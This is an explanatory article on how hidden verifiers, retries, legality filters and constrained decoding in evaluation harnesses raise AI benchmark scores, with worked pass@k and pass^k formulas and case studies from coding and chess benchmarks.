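# Hidden verifiers in AI evaluations and inflated capability estimates

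## What does a score measure when a verifier checks the answers first?

In an AI evaluation, software gives an AI system tasks, collects its answers and scores them. Most systems tested today are large language models, which produce text, code or commands in reply to a prompt. Developers use the scores to compare models, and companies and governments use them to judge which models are safe to release. Many evaluations also contain a verifier, which accepts, rejects or chooses among the model's outputs before the final grade. The score then measures the model and the verifier together, although people often quote it as if it measured the model alone.

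Suppose a model solves a programming problem in three attempts out of ten, and three laboratories test this same model with different harnesses. (A harness is the evaluation software that sends the model prompts, runs tools, handles errors and collects answers.) The first laboratory counts only the model's first answer, so the score is 30%. The second laboratory's harness checks each answer against an answer key and asks again after a wrong one, up to five attempts. Five independent attempts all fail about 17% of the time, so the score is 83%. The third laboratory's harness collects ten answers, and a second model picks one to submit. At least one of the ten is right 97% of the time, but if the second model picks a right one in only 70% of those cases, the score is 68%.

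Measurements on real tasks show the same spread. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. One agent, the model DeepSWE-preview in a harness called R2E-Gym, solved 34.4% of the problems on an average single attempt (pass@1). At least one of five attempts succeeded on 52.9% of them (pass@5), and all five succeeded on 15.5% (pass^5). In general, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. A harness that allowed five fresh attempts, with the benchmark's own tests as the verifier, would have reported 52.9%. The increase is smaller than in the invented case because real problems differ in difficulty, and extra attempts don't help on problems the agent always fails.

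### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one of them, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a token other than the most likely one; at temperature 0 it never does. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains that at higher temperatures, two replies to the same prompt may differ by a renamed variable or by an entirely different algorithm.

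Setting the temperature to 0 should remove the variation, but in practice it usually doesn't. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025), Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The replies differed because the server processes requests in batches, and the batch size varies with the server's load. Batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers, and rounding then makes the sums slightly different. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 replies were identical.

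Such small differences grow in long tasks because each step builds on the ones before. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of an agent often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. For each combination of model, harness and temperature, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not narrow the gap. A verifier turns this variation into a higher score. It could do little to raise the score of a model that gave the same wrong answer every time, unless the request to try again included new information.

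### Harness, verifier and grader

The harness includes much more than verification. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) includes the standing instructions to the model, the tools it can call, how the tools' output is returned, and how overlong conversations are trimmed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, add the functions that matter most here, which are validating outputs and determining when to retry and when to stop.

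The effect of the whole harness on a score depends on the test. On SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite results of 45.9% and 55.4% for one model, Claude Opus 4.5, under two harnesses. But when *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models through 642 tasks in three harnesses, the harness mainly affected token use. Kimi K3, for example, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different harnesses agree on the ranking of models and found values from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another, where higher means closer agreement. These harnesses differ in tools and memory as well as in checking, so none of the comparisons isolates the effect of a verifier.

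A verifier and a grader both judge outputs, but a verifier acts before the answer is final and affects which output becomes the answer, while a grader scores the answer afterwards. One test can do both jobs, as in Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to *ReAct Agent*, a page of UK AISI's documentation for the tool, the evaluator can allow an agent several attempts. Inspect then runs the task's own scorer on each submission, and the agent may try again after a wrong one. The default is a single attempt. UK AISI sensibly offers more because engineers fixing a bug also try several times, running tests to see whether each fix worked.

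Verifiers come in three main kinds. A legality filter removes outputs that break formal rules, such as illegal chess moves, without assessing quality. Rejection sampling draws outputs one at a time until the verifier accepts one or the attempts run out. In best-of-n, the harness draws n outputs and submits the one the verifier ranks highest. These kinds can overlap. For example, a chess program that requests another move after an illegal one is doing rejection sampling with only the rules of chess as its test. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, use "verification" only for accepting or rejecting each output by itself and call choosing the best one "ranking", though they note that other researchers often call rankers verifiers too.

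The same paper draws a distinction that matters more for the score, between oracle verifiers, which never accept a wrong answer, and imperfect verifiers, which sometimes do. Accepting a wrong answer is a false pass. A proof checker is the standard example of an oracle, and an answer key is another where one exists. An oracle may still reject a right answer, if it runs out of time, for instance, but that mostly means more attempts are needed. Unit tests, small programs that check whether code behaves as intended, are imperfect because they cover only some cases, and a language model acting as judge is imperfect in less predictable ways. In the opening example, the answer key was an oracle and the selecting model was not, which is why ten attempts earned less than five did.

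### Where a verifier can enter

Some of the entry points do not look like verification at all.

- A list of permitted actions. The harness in *LLM CHESS* (2025) lets a model request all legal moves before it chooses one. Jericho, the framework for text adventure games in *Interactive Fiction Games* (2019), builds such a list itself: it tries out candidate commands, keeps those that change the game world and restores the saved game after each. Its creators openly called this a handicap.
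- A constrained output format. The software blocks any token that would break a required template, so that malformed answers become rare or impossible.
- Retries after parsing errors. If the *LLM CHESS* harness cannot read a reply, it sends the model a list of valid actions and a request to pick one. Inspect can also repeat a request after a content filter has stopped the reply.
- Simulators that ignore invalid actions. ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, answers an ineffective command with "Nothing happens" and carries on, as a log in *RewardFlow* (2026) shows. The software in *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) went further and swapped invalid actions for random valid ones without the agent's knowledge. In one training set-up the agent kept whatever reward the random action earned.
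- Tests during the task. A coding agent runs unit tests and revises its work until they pass.
- A submission box that reports right or wrong. Inspect's documentation gives the example of a hacking exercise in which the model hunts for a secret string and has three tries.
- A model that selects. The same documentation sketches a best-of-n scheme with a second model as the judge.
- The exclusion of failed runs, which changes the score without changing any answer.
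- A person who picks results, as when somebody runs a prompt twenty times and publishes the best reply.

The exclusion of failed runs is the easiest of these to overlook. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four samples: one right answer, one wrong answer, one crash of the scoring code and one unreadable verdict from a grading model. Inspect drops the last two and reports an accuracy of one in two. That seems fair, since the model caused neither failure. Inspect's built-in answer-matching scorers count an answer in the wrong format as incorrect, but other evaluations exclude such answers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a test of how models communicate risk, excluded them. It warned that this could inflate its scores, so it also reported the chance that a model produces a correctly formatted answer within five attempts. Reruns raise a related problem, because when Inspect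 repeats a sample after a technical error, it may generate a new answer, giving the model a second attempt.

In extreme cases, a harness can complete nearly all of a task itself. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, in which an agent must fetch trade records page by page from an unreliable data service. The harness repeated failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, each scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The grader was also faulty, because it checked the form of a submission and gave invented records the same mark as real ones. The researchers then left the decisions to the models and graded the records against the truth. Scores then ranged from 0.974 (out of 1) for Claude-Fable-5 to zero for two older open models.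 Neither change alone had this effect. The zeros may overstate the weakness of those two models, because the new set-up also required them to write out the whole cleaned record set, a mechanical task that a model can fail even if it handled the faults correctly.

### Three meanings of "hidden"

A verifier can be hidden because nobody has disclosed it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that each published score comes from a model and a harness together, but that the harness is "rarely disclosed and almost never held constant across comparisons". When the harness is not disclosed, a reader cannot tell whether the model had one try or ten.

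Perhaps more often, the information is in a footnote or an appendix that few readers reach. *GameWorld* (2026), an evaluation of game-playing agents, reports the share of invalid actions separately from its main results and leaves the details of its legality checker to an appendix. This is ordinary scientific practice and no sign of concealment, but readers have to look beyond the headline score to work out how it was produced.

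In the remaining case, the harness is disclosed, but that information is lost when others quote the score. On September 3, 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores side by side, with their costs, on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% under a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. The opening of OpenAI's own announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% without naming the harness. The figure then spread in a comparison with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the comparison mixed two different tests. Constantin's own outlet, The Next Web, had also printed the comparison.

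The two harnesses in the Astra case differed in memory, and neither used a verifier. The standard harness let the model carry forward notes that it chose to keep, while the adapted one preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The case still shows how a score can become separated from its test conditions, and the use of a verifier can be left out in the same way. The remedies differ because an undisclosed verifier needs to be disclosed, whereas ARC Prize had disclosed everything and the conditions were left out later.

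### Unassisted reliability

Unassisted reliability is how often a model's first output is right when nothing outside the model screens, corrects or selects it. Some software must still send the prompt and read the reply, so no score is free of a harness. Checking within the model's own output counts as the model's work, so an answer is still unassisted if the model drafts a proof and fixes a gap in it before answering.

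The score without the verifier is the one to look for when a model will work where no verifier exists, or when comparing a new model with the last one to see whether it is better or merely had more help. For other purposes it is the wrong score. A company that will always run a model behind a verifier has good reason to care about the score with the verifier in place. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) recommend pass@k for cases such as code generation, where a person can look over several outputs and keep the best, and pass^k for an agent that acts without a person in the loop. In their example, an agent that rebooks flights with a 70% success rate has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but a 34.3% chance of succeeding all three times. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise treats both measures as useful and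 says the choice depends on what the product needs.

Whether a score is right depends on the claim someone bases on it, so there is no single true score. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues say that a score supports a claim about a model only if the harness leaves to the model every decision the benchmark is meant to measure. If it doesn't, they say the evaluator can either give those decisions back to the model or keep the harness and label the score as the performance of the whole system.

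## How much can each kind of verifier raise a score?

A legality filter is the easiest kind to work out. Suppose a model playing a game answers with a strong move with probability s, a weak but legal move with probability w, and an illegal move with probability i. The harness throws away illegal moves and repeats the same prompt until a legal one comes back. The chance that the final move is strong is then the strong share of the legal moves:

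s / (s + w) = s / (1 − i)

The filter divides the strong and weak shares by the same number, so the ratio between them stays as it was. A model that breaks the rules 5% of the time gains very little, since dividing by 0.95 turns a strong-move rate of 20% into 21%. A model that breaks them 40% of the time gains two thirds. This difference can reverse a ranking:

| | Strong | Weak | Illegal | Strong after filtering |
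|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 15% | 45% | 40% | 25% |
| Model Y | 20% | 75% | 5% | 21% |

Model Y leads without the filter, and model X leads with it. Both rankings are correct, because X chooses better moves when it follows the rules, while Y is more likely to produce a strong move when nothing checks the answer.

The number of retries also matters. If the harness allows only one retry, X reaches 15% + 0.4 × 15% = 21% and Y reaches 20% + 0.05 × 20% = 21%, so they tie. A second retry puts X ahead. If an illegal move instead forfeits the game, then over 40 moves at these rates, Y would avoid forfeiting in about 13% of games, and X in about one game in 750 million.

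The formula holds only if the harness repeats the same prompt. Adding a list of legal moves changes the prompt, which may change the relative probabilities the model assigns to those moves.

### Blocking tokens and rejecting whole outputs

Blocking illegal tokens while the model writes can give very different results from discarding illegal outputs after they are finished, even when both methods enforce the same rules. Blocking also takes much less compute.

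Suppose a model begins its output with token A 90% of the time and with token B 10% of the time. It reaches a legal ending 10% of the time after A and always after B. Out of 100 complete outputs, 9 are then legal and begin with A, and 10 are legal and begin with B. If a harness rejects illegal outputs after they are complete, 9 of the remaining 19, or 47%, begin with A. A harness that blocks individual tokens allows both A and B, because each can lead to a legal ending. It then steers the model to one, so 90% of the outputs begin with A.

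Either rejection or token blocking can give the higher score, depending on which answers are right. If the right answers are the ones that begin with B, rejection scores 53% and token blocking scores 10%, the same as the model would score with no filter. If the right answers are the legal ones that begin with A, rejection scores 47% and token blocking scores 90%.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, showed the problem on a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of 0s and 1s ending in 1, and about 90% of its outputs did end in 1. When they imposed a grammar that accepts 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1, token blocking reduced that share to 30%. The model was about equally likely to start with either digit, and once it had written a 0, only 00000 was legal. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, work through the same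 grammar for a model that picks every digit at random. The 17 legal strings are all equally likely, so rejection yields 00000 once in 17 times, whereas token blocking yields it half the time.

To match rejection, the harness would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would go on to produce a legal ending. Park and colleagues call this chance expected future grammaticality. In the example with A and B, the weights become 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so A's probability is again 47%. Token blocking in effect sets the chance to 1 for every token that can still lead to a legal ending. The exact chance is usually impractical to compute because it depends on every possible continuation.

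Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, proved that the two methods agree exactly when all permitted tokens are equally likely to lead to a valid output. They measured the disagreement for Qwen3-8B on a scale from 0 (identical distributions of outputs) to 1 (no overlap). It ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 on small sets of valid JSON, a common data format, and reached 0.996 on strings of balanced brackets, an extreme case. Without constraints, the model would have produced a valid bracket string about once in ten million tries, so rejection was impractical there.

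Several methods try to match the accuracy of rejection sampling with less computation. Park and colleagues proposed ASAp, an algorithm that starts as token blocking and learns from each output which beginnings tend to lead to dead ends. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) argues that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

Özgü and colleagues instead trained a small model, once for each grammar, to estimate the chance of a legal ending. This method's outputs were four to five times closer than token blocking's to the outputs of rejection, and it took at most 1.25 times as long to run.

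All these figures compare distributions of outputs, and a large difference between distributions may change a benchmark score only slightly. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) tested a method that accepts some distortion in exchange for speed, and found that it did about as well on tasks as methods without distortion. The gain also depends on the model. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that when the constraint fits the task, blocking tokens helps a small model (Gemma-2-2B) more than a large one (Qwen-2.5-32B). The filter formula gives the same result if small models break the rules more often than large ones.

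### Repeated attempts with an oracle verifier

A legality filter leaves weak moves in place. An oracle verifier removes every wrong answer, so its effect can be much larger. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case the harness has a right answer to submit, so the chance of success is

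1 − (1 − p)^n

Rejection sampling with a limit of n attempts and best-of-n with an oracle both give this score, but rejection sampling needs fewer attempts on average because it stops at the first success. Without a limit, the expected number of attempts E satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, because there is always a first attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the harness starts over. This gives E = 1/p. A model that succeeds 30% of the time needs 3.3 attempts on average, and one that succeeds 1% of the time needs 100. With a limit of n, the average is (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p. For p = 30% and a limit of five, that is 2.8 attempts, while best-of-5 always uses five.

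The formula also limits the gain. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds cannot exceed n times p, so n attempts multiply a score by n at most. Weak models come close to this limit. For example, ten attempts raise a success rate of 1% to 9.6%. Ten independent attempts can add at most about 70 percentage points, when p is about 23% and the score rises to 92%. Five attempts can add at most about 53 points. These limits apply to a whole benchmark because they apply to each task in it. A model that already succeeds 95% of the time can gain only five points.

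All of this depends on the verifier never accepting a wrong answer. If it sometimes does, each extra attempt is also another chance for a wrong answer to pass.

The evaluator can raise the score further by making the attempts more varied, for example by raising the sampling temperature. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, at different temperatures in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. For one version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 when a single attempt counted and 0.8 when one success in 100 was enough. Settings that suit a harness with an oracle can therefore make the model's first answer worse.

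### Tasks of unequal difficulty

A benchmark score is an average over tasks. Using the average success rate as p in the formula gives too high an answer unless all tasks are equally difficult. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The average is 36%, for which the formula predicts 98.8% success in ten attempts. Applying the formula to each problem separately gives almost 100%, 84% and 5%, an average of 63%.

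The error is just as visible on the full set of 164 problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each. For 100 attempts, applying the formula to this average gives almost 100%, but the measured figure was 70.2%.

Unequal difficulty also changes how fast the score rises. If the tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share unsolved after n attempts is on average 1/(n + 1). Ten attempts leave 9% unsolved and 100 attempts leave 1%. If every task had a success rate of one half, ten attempts would leave only 0.1%.

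Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found this slow rise when they sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem. They distinguish coverage (another name for pass@k) from precision, the ability to pick a right answer out of the samples. An oracle makes precision perfect, so the score equals coverage. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces the slow rise to the mix of problems. On any single problem, the negative logarithm of pass@k, which is zero when success is certain, shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over all problems, it shrinks only as a power law, because a few problems have tiny success rates.

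The point is clearest with two hypothetical models. One solves each task on half of its attempts, while the other always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Always solves half the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds (pass@10) is 1 − (1 − p)^10, and the chance that all ten succeed (pass^10) is p^10. An oracle verifier with ten attempts makes the first model, which has a fair chance at every task, look nearly perfect. It doesn't raise the score of the second, which always solves some tasks and never solves the others. You can't tell the two models apart from one run of the benchmark. The first is far more useful behind a proof checker, and the second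 is safer to leave unattended if its users know which tasks it can do.

Real models fall somewhere between the two. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k with a test of customer-service agents. The best agent, built on GPT-4o, completed about 61% of retail tasks in a single trial and about 25% in all eight trials. If every task had been equally difficult, the second figure would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%.

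An oracle can also hide a real improvement. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compared the model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after further training on business tasks. The training raised the average single-attempt success rate in all five business areas, including from 48% to 62% in banking support. But at pass@5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20, which allows 20 attempts with an oracle, it had almost disappeared. The training had mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

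### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

In practice nobody knows p. An evaluator runs each task a number of times and estimates the two measures from the results. In the standard notation, n now stands for the number of independent attempts the evaluator ran on a task, c for the number that succeeded, and k for the number of attempts the score is about, which cannot exceed n. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The estimators are

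pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

pass^k = average over tasks of [C(c, k) / C(n, k)]

The first comes from Chen and colleagues and the second from Yao and colleagues. Both use every possible group of k attempts among the n. C(n, k) counts all the groups, C(n − c, k) counts those with only failures, and C(c, k) counts those with only successes.

Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts at a task and k is 2. Of the 45 possible pairs of attempts, 21 contain two failures and 3 contain two successes. So pass@2 is 24/45, or 53%, and pass^2 is 3/45, or 7%.

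The estimators above use each run at most once per group and are right on average. A simpler method is to take 3/10 as p in the formulas for known probabilities, which gives 51% for pass@k and 9% for pass^k, but this shortcut is biased. Chen and colleagues warn that its pass@k estimates are too low on average, and Milletarì and Kundu show that its pass^k estimates are too high. The shortcut amounts to drawing attempts with replacement, so it can count the same run twice, whereas a real second attempt would be a new run. The difference between the two methods shrinks as n grows.

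No estimator can make up for too few runs. If all ten attempts at a task fail, the estimate of pass@k is zero for every k up to ten, yet a model with a 5% success rate fails ten times in a row 60% of the time.

The n and c in the pass@k formula must also count whole attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* describes a mistake in which the evaluator instead sets n to the number of unit tests and c to the number of tests passed. A single program that passes 4 of 10 tests has failed, but with these inputs the formula gives a pass@5 of 97.6%.

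### Retries with error messages

The formulas so far apply to fresh attempts, each from the original prompt. Many harnesses instead show the model its failed answer, often with an error message, and ask for a correction. The second attempt then depends on the first. Write p₁ for the chance that the first attempt succeeds, p₂ for the chance that the second succeeds after the first has failed, and so on. The chance of success within n attempts becomes

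1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

For fresh attempts at one task, these probabilities are all equal and the earlier formula applies. With feedback, they can be higher or lower, and the evaluator cannot calculate them from pass@1.

When a retry prompt includes the failed answer and an error message, the answer sometimes does more harm than the message does good. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave three small coding models up to eight retries on 378 short programming tasks. In one condition the harness repeated the original prompt. In others it added the failed program, with or without the test results. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 74.9% of tasks with the plain repeat and 68.8% when it saw its failed program. Adding the test results made no detectable difference. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries,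 compared with 2% to 14% for fresh attempts.

The penalty was smaller for stronger models, and at 7 billion parameters Verma found no significant difference. The result is therefore weak evidence about today's leading models, which may make much better use of an error message. For any model, though, the measured benefit of retries depends on what they are compared with. The smallest model scored 12.2 points higher with retries that included test results than with a single attempt, but 6.1 points lower than with the same number of fresh attempts.

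Feedback can also raise the score well above what fresh attempts would achieve. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) had a model write programs for a simulated robot arm and collected 252 that failed. Within five retries, fresh attempts recovered 68.3% of the failures. When the harness added short instructions matched to the type of failure, such as to grasp an object before lifting it, the model recovered 85.3%.

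The gain seems to have come from general advice about the task rather than from the diagnosis. Recovery was 86.1% with instructions meant for a different type of failure, and also with one fixed set of instructions per task, although the margins of error allow for differences of several points. Part of the score in such a harness therefore depends on whoever wrote the messages, and bad advice can lower it. In a task where the robot had to pick up a nut by its rim, the instructions were to grasp the centre, and recovery fell from 97.5% to 82.5%.

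Aphale and Singh also tried showing the model its failed program and asking for an edit, which recovered only 21.4%. They changed the wording of the request too, so the cause is uncertain, but the figure is consistent with Verma's finding that a failed program can hinder a model. The fair baseline for a retry loop is the same number of fresh attempts, and any gain above it is the effect of the feedback.

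### Guessing with feedback

When a task has few possible answers, even feedback that only marks a guess as wrong is informative. Suppose there are N possible answers and the model guesses at random, but never repeats a guess the harness has rejected. Its chance of success within k guesses is k/N. Independent guesses would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^k, which is lower because they can repeat.

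On a question with four options, three guesses with feedback succeed 75% of the time, compared with 58% for three independent guesses. A fourth guess with feedback always succeeds. On a true-or-false question, a model that remembers its first answer is always right by the second attempt. Guessing becomes much less effective as the number of possible answers grows, and with 1,000 of them, ten guesses succeed only 1% of the time. But if the harness replies "too high" or "too low", each guess can halve the range, so ten guesses are enough to find any whole number from 1 to 1,000.

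If a harness consults the answer key and asks again only after a wrong answer, the request itself reveals that the answer was wrong, even if the harness never says so. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) therefore treats results from such loops as a measure of what an oracle can achieve, not of the model's ability to correct itself.

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) includes a scoring scheme for multiple-choice tests that allows retries but gives less credit for each one. The evaluator tells the model which options were wrong. With four options, a right answer earns 1 on the first attempt, 2/3 on the second, 1/3 on the third and nothing on the fourth. Pure guessing still earns an average of one half, twice what it earns with a single attempt, so scores from the two kinds of test are not comparable.

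## What happens to a chess rating when illegal moves are screened out?

Chess is useful for studying a legality filter because a short program can check whether any move is legal. Ratings make the filter's effect easy to interpret. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win.

Experiments in 2023 and 2024 found that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continues a text rather than converses, could play surprisingly competent chess when its prompt looked like the printed record of a game. According to *LLM CHESS*, much of this early work relied on few models and idealised prompts. In late 2026, a public leaderboard that uses the rating scale of Lichess, a free chess site, rated GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct at 1643. Over 118 games, 99.6% of its first attempts at a move were legal. The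 conversational version, GPT-3.5-turbo, was rated at −500, and 47.8% of its first attempts were legal. Most later models are also conversational, so anyone who wanted them to finish a game had to decide how to handle illegal moves.

### How much help the rules allow

A harness can show the model its legal moves and let it try again after a failed attempt. *LLM CHESS*, in which over 50 models played an opponent that moved at random, did both. A model could request the list, and it had three attempts at each step and up to ten steps per move before it forfeited the game. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) had 13 models play one another, some with the list in the prompt and some without, and allowed five retries. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) always supplied the list, and a model lost only after ten illegal moves in a row. The Lichess-scale leaderboard is much stricter.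 It provides no list and allows one retry after telling the model that its move was illegal.

At Google's Kaggle Game Arena, an exhibition tournament in August 2025, models had four attempts at each move. *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* (Pinhata, 2025) reported that Kimi K2 forfeited all four of its games against OpenAI's o3, each within eight moves. Kimi K2 played known openings well but went wrong once it left them. Only one of the day's four matches had more checkmates than forfeits.

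Forfeits also decided many games under the more generous rules of *ChessArena*. Of 1,218 games, 31.1% ended because a model could not produce a legal move, and 25.2% ended in checkmate. The random player, which always moves legally, finished above several language models and won mostly through their forfeits.

*LLM CHESS* offers models a list of legal moves because, without it, many would be expected to cluster at the bottom, where the benchmark could not tell them apart. Even with the list, no non-reasoning model scored above 50% against an opponent that played random moves. Failures to follow the harness's instructions ended 71.9% of non-reasoning models' games, compared with 24.4% for reasoning models.

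### The same models with and without the list

Liu and colleagues tested models on 1,000 single positions in both conditions. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, chose a legal move 96.2% of the time with the list and 9.8% without it. But even with the list, it picked one of the three best moves (as judged by the chess engine Stockfish) slightly less often than the random player, which did so 14.8% of the time.

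Stronger models give a more mixed picture:

| | Legal, with list | Legal, without | Top-three move, with list | Top-three move, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.6% | 68.4% | 26.1% | 18.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 82.5% | 32.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 71.6% | 25.9% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | 85.5% | 37.6% | 40.5% |
| o3 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 58.7% | 62.0% |

GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 all found top moves more often without the list of legal moves. Liu and colleagues suggest that the list can discourage thinking. In their examples, a model given the list just names a move, while the same model without it works through the position piece by piece and chooses a better one. They did not measure how often this happens, so their explanation remains a plausible guess.

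GPT-4.1 still did worse overall without the list of legal moves, because more than a quarter of its moves were illegal. Another measure in the paper compares the winning chances after the model's move with the average over all legal moves, and counts an illegal move as having no chance of winning. On this measure, GPT-4.1's advantage over the average fell from 20.5% to 6.2% without the list, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 46.5% to 36.5%. The list made almost no difference for o3 (80.1% with it and 80.2% without).

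GPT-4.1 might play better if the harness withheld the list of legal moves and rejected illegal ones than if it supplied the list. Without the list, 41% of the model's legal moves were top moves, compared with 27% with it. But 41% is probably too high an estimate for a harness that rejects illegal moves, because the positions where GPT-4.1 finds a legal move unaided may be easier, and retries would add moves from harder ones.

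In full games, the list raised the rating in all eight pairs that Liu and colleagues report:

| | With list | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, blindfold | 1625 | 1588 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1686 | 1623 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1553 | 1482 | 71 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 1830 | 1743 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1819 | 1616 | 203 |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess | 1776 | 1472 | 304 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, blindfold | 1687 | 1276 | 411 |
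| GPT-4.1, blindfold | 1699 | 1237 | 462 |

Most of the individual differences are uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 95% interval was 1659 to 1979 with the list (18 games) and 1469 to 1762 without it (28 games), so the two overlap. The two largest differences are more certain because their intervals do not overlap. Both come from blindfold games, in which the model sees the moves played so far but no board, and must work out where the pieces are. A list of legal moves reveals much of this, so some of the gain in these games comes from information about the position, not just from filtering.

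None of the eight comparisons measures play without any filter, because the five retries applied in both conditions.

*LLM CHESS* also tested Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini without the list of legal moves. Both scored lower without it when the board was shown the same way, in FEN, a one-line notation that also records which castling moves are still available. On the benchmark's scale, where 100 means winning every game and 50 means as many wins as losses, Grok 3 Mini fell from 63.3 to 36.7 and o4-mini from 95.0 to 86.7. Each run had 30 games, so o4-mini's loss of 8.3 points amounts to two and a half games and could easily be chance. The paper's main text describes o4-mini's change as a gain because it compares the FEN runs without the list to the standard harness, which draws the board as a grid of chess symbols. In that harness, with the list, o4-mini scored 73.3 and Grok 3 Mini 61.7. The paper's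 appendix recognises that the FEN runs with the list are the right baselines.

Scores also depend on how the model gets the list. When the harness put it directly in the prompt instead of making the model request it, o4-mini's score rose from 73.3 to 93.3 and Grok 3 Mini's from 61.7 to 68.3. Requesting the list is one more step at which a model can fail. The standard harness also slightly rewards mistakes, because the error message after an illegal move includes the position in FEN, which is more complete than the board the model sees by default.

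### What retries hide

The highest-rated language model in *ChessArena* was o3, at 1948, even though the harness could not find a move in 51.1% of its attempts. Another 1.6% contained a readable but illegal move. The remaining 47.3% were legal, so o3 needed about two attempts per move. If first attempts failed as often as attempts in general, a harness with no retries would have ended a typical o3 game within a move or two, and o3 would have finished near the bottom. Formatting errors would have caused almost all of that drop. In the single-position test, 98% of o3's moves were legal even without the list of legal moves.

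An experiment in *LLM CHESS* also separates chess skill from formatting. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned well about chess but often broke the harness's instructions. The researchers had such models propose answers and GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker player that reliably follows instructions, write the final one. Every game then ran to its natural end, and the combination won far more often than the reasoning models alone.

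Retries also hide illegal moves. In the chess games of *SPIN-Bench*, Qwen2.5-72B made 0.265 illegal moves per turn, or about one every four turns, but lost only 6.9% of its games because of them, so the results alone give little idea of how often it broke the rules. The models in that study are now old, but the figures still show that failures come in clusters.

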